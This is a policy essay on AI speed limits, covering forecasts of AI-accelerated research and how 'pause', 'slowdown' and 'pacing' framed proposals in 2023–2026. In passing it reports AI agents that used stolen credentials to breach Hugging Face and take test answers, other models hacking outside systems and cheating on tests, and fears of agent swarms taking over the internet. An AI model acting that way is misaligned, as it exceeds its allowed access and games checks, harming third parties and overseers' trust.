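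METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest single reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

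Lifland and his co-authors took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

This estimate relies heavily on one company. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models might have scored below their true ability, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, which by the same arithmetic would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Google had reported in October that AI was not significantly accelerating its research overall.

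Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This precaution makes sense for anyone worried about racing, but it leaves a government without the evidence it would need to set a baseline.

Even with the same starting evidence, different methods give dates more than a year apart for the superhuman AI researcher:

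| What Lifland and colleagues projected forward | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| How much each gain on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| How much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

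If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, people would say Plan A delays it by twelve years instead of ten, although the plan itself hasn't changed. More importantly, in the scenario a new president makes the deal with China after taking office in 2029, which is probably too late on the new forecast. Lifland and his colleagues now want the whole industry to pause before governments negotiate an agreement.

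### How reliable the forecasts have been

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

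In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

His explanation bears on the choice of baseline. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would continue at the faster rate or return to its earlier one. Todd often guessed halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. Both trends were part of the historical record, so a regulator who set a limit at "the historical rate" in early 2025 would have had to choose between them, and each choice would have led to a different rule.

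Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged the median predictions for 2025 to be mostly good. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath and it scored 40.7%, though they underestimated its progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do and still be right about its economic effects, so a baseline for one is a poor guide to the other.

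### Measuring speed against the past

Since forecasts are so unstable, a government might prefer to tie its limit to a speed that companies have already reached, because it would not need to know what would have happened otherwise. But it would have to choose a fixed period. METR compares Anthropic with its own record from March 2024 to October 2025, while Forethought's proposed alarm used the pace of 2020–23. A limit of "no faster than last year" would become looser the longer legislators took to pass it. If METR is right about Anthropic, such a limit would permit about twice as much progress in late 2026 as it would have a year earlier.

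Acceleration is also hard to measure. When METR varied its method, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kokotajlo similarly says that the best models now do so well on METR's time-horizon tests that it is hard to tell whether the trend has accelerated.

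### Measuring against a fixed level

A capability ceiling avoids the question of speed. Under Plan A, governments would stop AI progress at about the level of top human experts, and they could hold it there indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. People with different forecasts would disagree only about when companies will reach the ceiling. Lifland and his colleagues might expect that within a year or so, while Timothy B. Lee would expect it to take much longer.

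The ceiling needs its own justification. Plan A sets its ceiling on the view that people can still control AI systems of that ability in guarded data centres. When a commenter doubted this, a co-author replied that governments would then have to stop at whatever lower level still allowed control. A ceiling also depends on tests, and Kinniment and colleagues' warning applies to levels as much as to speeds.

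### Measuring against people's capacity to adapt

The commenter who wanted 50–100 years judged speed by how quickly people can change their working lives and institutions. By this measure, Plan A is extremely fast. Its employment rate falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% about ten years later, or more than five percentage points a year. In the economists' median forecast, the share of people working or looking for work falls by less than a fifth of a point a year. Plan A's decline is about thirty times as fast, though the two measures differ slightly because the economists' measure includes jobseekers.

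Kokotajlo accepts that people will keep thinking at their usual speed while AI systems think 100 times as fast. He expects social change to happen at some speed in between, because people will have AI assistants. Capacity to adapt is therefore hard to use as a limit, since better AI may let people handle more change, and the permitted speed would then depend on how far AI had advanced. Governments would also have to decide what to measure. In Plan A, almost everyone loses their job but the dividend leaves them much richer, and people could reasonably disagree about whether society had adapted.

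### Measuring against risk

Under a risk ceiling like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, speed matters only to the extent that it adds risk. Even Plan A is far from cautious by this standard, since Kokotajlo estimates that it carries a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Alexander also argues against delaying AI forever. More time for alignment work lowers the risk from AI, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that advanced AI might prevent. At some point the added exposure outweighs the reduction in AI risk. He thinks this tradeoff would justify a delay of decades but not centuries.

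To illustrate the trade-off, suppose AI carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, each extra year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and other disasters have a 0.2% chance of happening each year. The first year of delay removes 1.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds only 0.2 points of other risk. After about 19 years, another year would remove only 0.2 points of AI risk, so waiting would no longer be worthwhile. If a year of preparation removed only a hundredth of the remaining AI risk, even the first year of delay would not be worthwhile.

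The calculation depends on how much a year of preparation helps, not on last year's pace of AI progress or the forecast for next year. But the benefit of preparation is at least as hard to estimate as the pace of progress.

### Limits that matter only if progress accelerates

A government can make policy without deciding whose forecast is right. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) advises policymakers to choose policies that would work under various timetables. Similarly, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, gives officials five contrasting futures to plan for.

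The 26× limit from the worked example would suit this approach. Someone who expects effective compute to keep growing 14× a year can support the limit because, in their view, it would never affect anyone, while someone who expects 171× can support it because it would gain nine months. As the AI Futures Project points out, people with such different forecasts can also agree on the nine-month rule on research models. The same is true of Buterin's agreed triggers.

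The sceptic would make a small concession in this bargain. Companies would have to admit auditors and keep records, and critics such as Séb Krier object to giving governments that kind of access whether or not they use it to stop anything. Measurement errors would also matter. On a logarithmic scale, the 26× limit allows progress about 1.24 times as fast as last year's. METR's alternative estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the company would comply under one reasonable method and be moving at more than twice the permitted speed under another.

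The bargain also doesn't help people who want different outcomes. The commenter who wants an immediate stop to general-purpose research gets nothing from a rule that permits last year's pace. An accelerationist who expects and welcomes an explosion would oppose the rule for the same reason that others support it.

An agreement on a limit is also easiest to reach while neither side knows whether the limit would apply. If METR's central estimate is right, a 26× limit would now restrict Anthropic as soon as it took effect. A legislator who once supported such a limit because it would probably never apply would have to decide whether to support one that applied immediately.

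## How the words pause, slowdown and pacing affect reception

Most legislators and voters who take a side on a speed limit will never read its terms. They will hear that someone wants to pause AI, slow it down or pace it. Some supporters of limits think the choice of word matters a great deal. Three appeals whose backers favoured different words allow a rough comparison: the 2023 open letter, Plan A, and a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies.

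### The 2023 letter

The 2023 letter had "pause" in its title and asked for a halt of at least six months to the largest training runs. No leading laboratory agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed any such pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought six months was far too little and did not sign. Others objected that each pause would deprive people of the knowledge they gain from new models and shrink the lead over less scrupulous developers.

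These critics objected to the halt itself, its length or its target, so they would probably have objected to the same request under another name. The word "pause" may have done more harm later, when opponents had it ready to describe any proposal to gain time.

### Plan A in five words

Under the heading "You Only Get Five Words", Mowshowitz argues in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that most people who discuss the plan will not read it and will condense it to a few sentences. He expected these ideas to survive, with the most prominent first:

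1. Slow down AI development.
2. Make a deal with China to do it.
3. Monitor the world's main sources of compute.
4. Threaten to destroy chips if someone breaks the deal.
5. Expect everything to happen very fast anyway.

The idea that most distinguishes Plan A from an ordinary slowdown is last on the list, so people who shorten the list cut it first.

On the day of the release, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* summed up the prescription as "slow everything down". Mowshowitz calls this "not technically wrong" but open to an obvious misinterpretation. The word "everything" is misleading because the plan would let compute grow about ten-thousandfold. The Axios article explains the 2040 date, the transparency rules and the aim of spreading power across more companies and countries, but leaves out the growth in compute and the economic boom.

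The plan's authors supplied much of the language themselves, so a journalist who wrote "slow" was describing the plan as they had pitched it. Axios quotes their call for a "verified slowdown" and for companies to scale "slowly and safely". Kokotajlo told the reporter that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare.

Richard Ngo wanted to remove all the dates from the plan because he worried that readers would fixate on 2040 and ignore the details. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought critics would then have mocked the plan for having no dates, and that people who stop at a headline were never going to engage with the rest.

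He based his five-word rule on reading many reactions, but he did not count them. His own survey contains some evidence against the rule. The ten most common criticisms he listed did not cover a large percentage of the responses in his open thread. Readers who follow AI closely evidently picked up far more than five ideas. The rule may hold for the wider public, but such readers are poor evidence either way.

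### Opponents of anything called a slowdown

Mowshowitz also describes critics who are "opposed to anything vibing with the words 'slowdown' or 'pause'" and who give standard replies without looking at the details. His main example is Maxwell Tabarrok, who asked whether the best plan was still "pause and let us figure out what to do". This misdescribed Plan A, as Larsen told him.

Tabarrok summed up Plan A in a word its authors would not have chosen, but he also gave reasons, such as the harm to property rights, that would apply to the plan under any name. Mowshowitz favours slowing down under some conditions, and he warns that he has put the criticisms in his own words and does not expect the critics to recognise themselves in them. His account shows that supporters believe the words provoke a reflexive reaction, but it is weak evidence that this reaction decides anyone's position.

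### What the July 2026 statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is a few sentences long. Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

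The signatories wanted preparation, and no company would have had to change its speed even if the government had agreed the next day. The text does not use the words "pause" or "slowdown", but it does use "slow" in a remark about the competitive pressure that keeps any company from slowing alone.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The count reached 1,224 a day later and eventually passed 1,300. Using LinkedIn figures for workforce size, Andrew Trask estimated early on that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Senior signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

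OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios.

The statement appeared one week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked outside companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test they were working on. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

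### From tools to a slowdown

Some outlets made the request sound stronger than it was. The clearest example is Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Its first paragraph correctly describes tools that would make it possible to slow AI "if necessary", but the headline leaves out both the tools and the condition.

Other headlines changed the wording less. Fortune's headline for Nolan's article mentioned help with "building an AI slowdown plan", though the article explained that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the moment. The Next Web gave one article two titles. Search engines show Stan (2026) as *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, while the headline on the page has insiders asking for "a way to slow AI down". Someone there evidently thought the two verbs were interchangeable, or that readers would understand "slow"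 more easily.

Many outlets kept the original word, "pace". The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, collected headlines that used it from Bloomberg, NBC News, Politico and The Information. Reuters avoided it and wrote of an effort to "manage risks". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) used quotation marks to show that the term was the signatories' own, but left out the tools.

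These few headlines were the ones at hand, so they don't give a reliable rate of distortion. They do show that a new word can last through a news cycle, at least when it is in the title of a text short enough to quote. Plan A was a long scenario with many supplements, so journalists had far more to cut.

### Whether "pacing" is clear or vague

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks "pacing" was a very strong choice of word. It separates controlling the speed of AI from halting it, and the rest of the sentence it appears in separates preparing to act from acting. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want the government to be able to carry one out, which was roughly Mowshowitz's own position until the Hugging Face breach. On this view, "pacing" attracted support because it accurately described a moderate request.

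Nate Soares of MIRI called "pace" a "weasel-word". He was pleased that the statement existed, but thought much of it let people agree without meaning the same thing. His best example is the phrase "address emerging risks". He argued that a reader might take it to cover models that break into other companies' systems, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories. He agreed that "address emerging risks" was "maximally ambiguous on purpose".

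The signatories' own comments, which Mowshowitz reproduces, support Soares on one point. They had very different policies in mind:

- Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when anyone would need to lower the rate of AI development, and wanted a plan in case they did.
- An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight against a permanent pause.
- Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".
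- Micah Carroll, another colleague, thought people might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

All four could sincerely sign, because tools for checking what other companies and countries are doing would help with each of these policies. The request was clear about the next step but left the eventual policy vague. That is a reasonable way to build a coalition for verification research, but the signatures are little evidence of how many of the 1,300 would support a particular limit. Ball and Carroll would probably disagree as soon as a government proposed a numerical limit.

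Another advantage of "pacing", which neither man mentions, is that it implies no baseline. "Slowdown" leads people to ask what AI would be slower than, and then to argue about forecasts. A rule that let AI improve faster than last year but more slowly than forecasters expect might not count as a slowdown, but it would clearly count as pacing. It would also easily fit the AI Futures Project's definition, which concerns when companies develop systems above a given capability. Supporters can argue that "pacing" is precise because it covers exactly what they want to control. Critics can reply that the public would still like to know how fast AI will improve.

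The signatories' stated reasons also suggest that what the letter asked for mattered more than its choice of verb. viemccoy called it the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something companies could not do on their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said having the option was obviously good. Neither credited the word "pace". However, people do not always know what persuaded them, and some might have refused to read past a title with "pause" in it.

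### Why the three cases cannot settle it

*Pacing the Frontier* won backing from companies that had ignored the 2023 letter's request. It would be easy to credit the new word, but nearly everything else was different as well:

| | 2023 letter | Plan A | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent word | Pause | Slowdown | Pace |
| Request | Halt the largest training runs for at least six months | Delay superintelligence to 2040 through a US–China deal | Develop tools for controlling the pace |
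| Immediate cost to companies | High | None until a deal, then high | Almost none |
| Backers | Over 31,000 people, from many fields | A small research group and its supporters | Over 1,300 employees of frontier companies |
| Recent event | Release of GPT-4 | Disclosure of Claude Mythos's hacking ability | Breach of Hugging Face |

A laboratory can endorse a government study of verification without delaying a product, and that difference alone could explain the companies' behaviour. AI had also become much more capable between 2023 and 2026, and even Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

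Anthropic's case comes closer to changing only the wording, because one proposal was given two names within two months. In June 2026 the company published research on AI that improves itself, and Axios described it as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. An academic commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also called the proposal an initiative to pause frontier development, though with strict limitations, and explained that labs would coordinate to slow or pause training. When Anthropic endorsed the July statement, it said the same research pointed to the need for tools to "pace" the frontier. Nobody measured whether readers liked the proposal less when it was called a pause.

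### Amodei's essay and the return of "slow"

In September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed. He still wrote about pacing, but now said that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) lists his three steps: independent evaluators with employee-level access, coordination among frontier companies, and international cooperation. He did not want to halt training or technical progress, and he wrote that "progress will still seem fast".

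Headlines about a slowdown were fair this time. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports more or less what Dario Amodei wrote. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which described a call for a "global slowdown". "Global" needs some qualification, because Amodei thought democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

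The essay gives some support to people who suspected that "pacing" was a softer name for a slowdown. Within seven weeks, Amodei, one of the statement's most prominent signatories, had gone from asking for the means to slow down to asking for a slowdown. But he also had a new reason to ask for one. Anthropic had just disclosed another case of a model hacking outside systems, and he feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

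Careful wording did little to protect him from doubts about his motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their models scared them, but to stop pretending that they needed permission or that their motives were purely altruistic. He thought they feared being sued over a damaging cyberattack. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* charges instead that Amodei's proposals would suppress open-source rivals and require tests only rich companies could afford. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, defended the July signatories against such suspicions, saying that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. That may well be true, but sincere people can still propose rules that happen to help their employers.

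Amodei thinks people react differently to these proposals because they start from different assumptions about regulation. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to assume all regulation slows technology and helps incumbents, while people outside that circle tend to see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple. If he is right about the audiences, wording that reassures one may put off the other.

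### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected the September appeal the next day. He said that warnings about AI were exaggerated and came from "negative forces", and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He did say that the government could "put guardrails" on AI. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports his view that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

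Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, but House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that there should be none because China would overtake the US. His reply fits Mowshowitz's complaint that opponents ignore the distinction between pacing and stopping. But Johnson's argument about China would apply to any limit that slowed American companies, so better wording could not remove his and Trump's reason for refusing. Amodei had tried to address the concern about China by tying the slowdown to the American lead and asking for tighter controls on chips and distillation.

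Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, adds that Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. This request is narrower than a national speed limit, and companies cannot grant themselves the waiver. Sacks's "go ahead" did not address the request.

The administration had already held back some AI models without calling it a slowdown. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes two June directives that took a more cautious approach to AI security while professing to speed up the adoption of advanced models. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models,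 but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

This contrast is some of the better evidence that labels matter in Washington. Officials who rejected a slowdown accepted weeks of delay when it was framed as export control or security. The evidence is not conclusive, because holding back particular models that can hack is a different policy from slowing research across the industry. A security label also does not guarantee acceptance. In May, Trump had called off the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models about three hours before the ceremony. Nobody had proposed a slowdown, but according to Lawfare, Sacks had reportedly raised concerns that even a voluntary system could turn into licensing and slow American AI.

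Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive in September, and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Among Democrats, however, the push for a data centre moratorium was "going mainstream in the party" by July, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*. The idea gained ground even though "moratorium" is the bluntest of the available terms, probably because many of its supporters were worried about electricity bills and water.

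State legislators took another approach and led with incidents. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws pointed to AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies, and called this "a warning shot to us all". A reader can take these incidents seriously without having a view on how fast AI should advance.

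One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that any such letter would move the federal government, and compared it to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons. This reader thought open letters work when employees put pressure on their own managers. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found open letters very useful because officials know they cannot judge the technology themselves, and a credible public statement gives them cover to act. If so, who signs the letter probably matters more than which verb it uses.

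### Responses abroad

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote in September that the administration and its allies were alone in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. She wrote that even Xi Jinping's position contrasted with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

China has been building its own system of AI governance, but that does not mean it has accepted a joint limit. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Its title also warns readers not to count them out. The choice of an English verb is unlikely to decide such talks, because each side will consider what it would have to give up and whether it could verify the other's compliance.

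### Pauses that companies chose

The companies themselves kept using the word "pause." Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted its researchers' access to it. In September, Altman told Fortune that company officials had discussed pausing tests to make the technology safer. He also said he would delay OpenAI's public share offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

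A pause of this kind has little in common with the one proposed in the 2023 letter. OpenAI decided when to stop and resume, and its rivals could carry on, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted a public, verifiable halt that included all the key developers. Someone who hears that a company has "paused" may imagine something much broader than a stop to repair its test environment.

OpenAI makes a stronger commitment in its safety policy, where it pledges to stop developing models that reach its "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the breach may have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm it. A precise trigger would be more useful here than a better word, because it would let outsiders tell whether the company had kept its promise.

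### What the polls measure

Americans are much less wary of slowing AI than their president is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on 8 October that, in an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll, 64% of US adults described the speed of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". Only about half thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, the reason Trump and Johnson gave for refusing to slow down. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

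A majority who think AI is moving too fast may still disagree about the remedy, with some wanting a moratorium and others a slightly later release date. But they are objecting to the speed of AI today, and many speed limits would slow it only relative to a forecast. Under some of these limits, AI could still improve faster than it did last year, which these people would like even less. Calling such a limit a slowdown might win their support at first but lose it once they noticed that AI was speeding up.

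CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises a September poll as finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That suggests the word "slow" does not put off the general public, though its effect in Washington may differ. But "slow" and "stop" describe different policies, so the gap in support is not an effect of wording, and people may simply prefer the milder policy.

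Neither result isolates the effect of calling the same limit a pause, a slowdown or pacing. To do that, a pollster would have to describe one rule in identical terms to everyone and vary only its name at random. The number of people needed for each name is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who support the rule and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. If about 60% support the rule, a pollster who wants to detect a gap of five percentage points needs about 1,500 people for each name, or 4,500 for all three.

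The same survey could test whether "pacing" attracts support because people understand it or because it is vague. Half of each group would see only the name, and the other half would also read what the rule does. Everyone would then say how fast they expected AI to improve under it. If "pacing" is clear, people who saw only the name should guess about right, and support should be about as high among those who read the details. If it is vague, the guesses should vary widely, and support should be lower among those who read the details.
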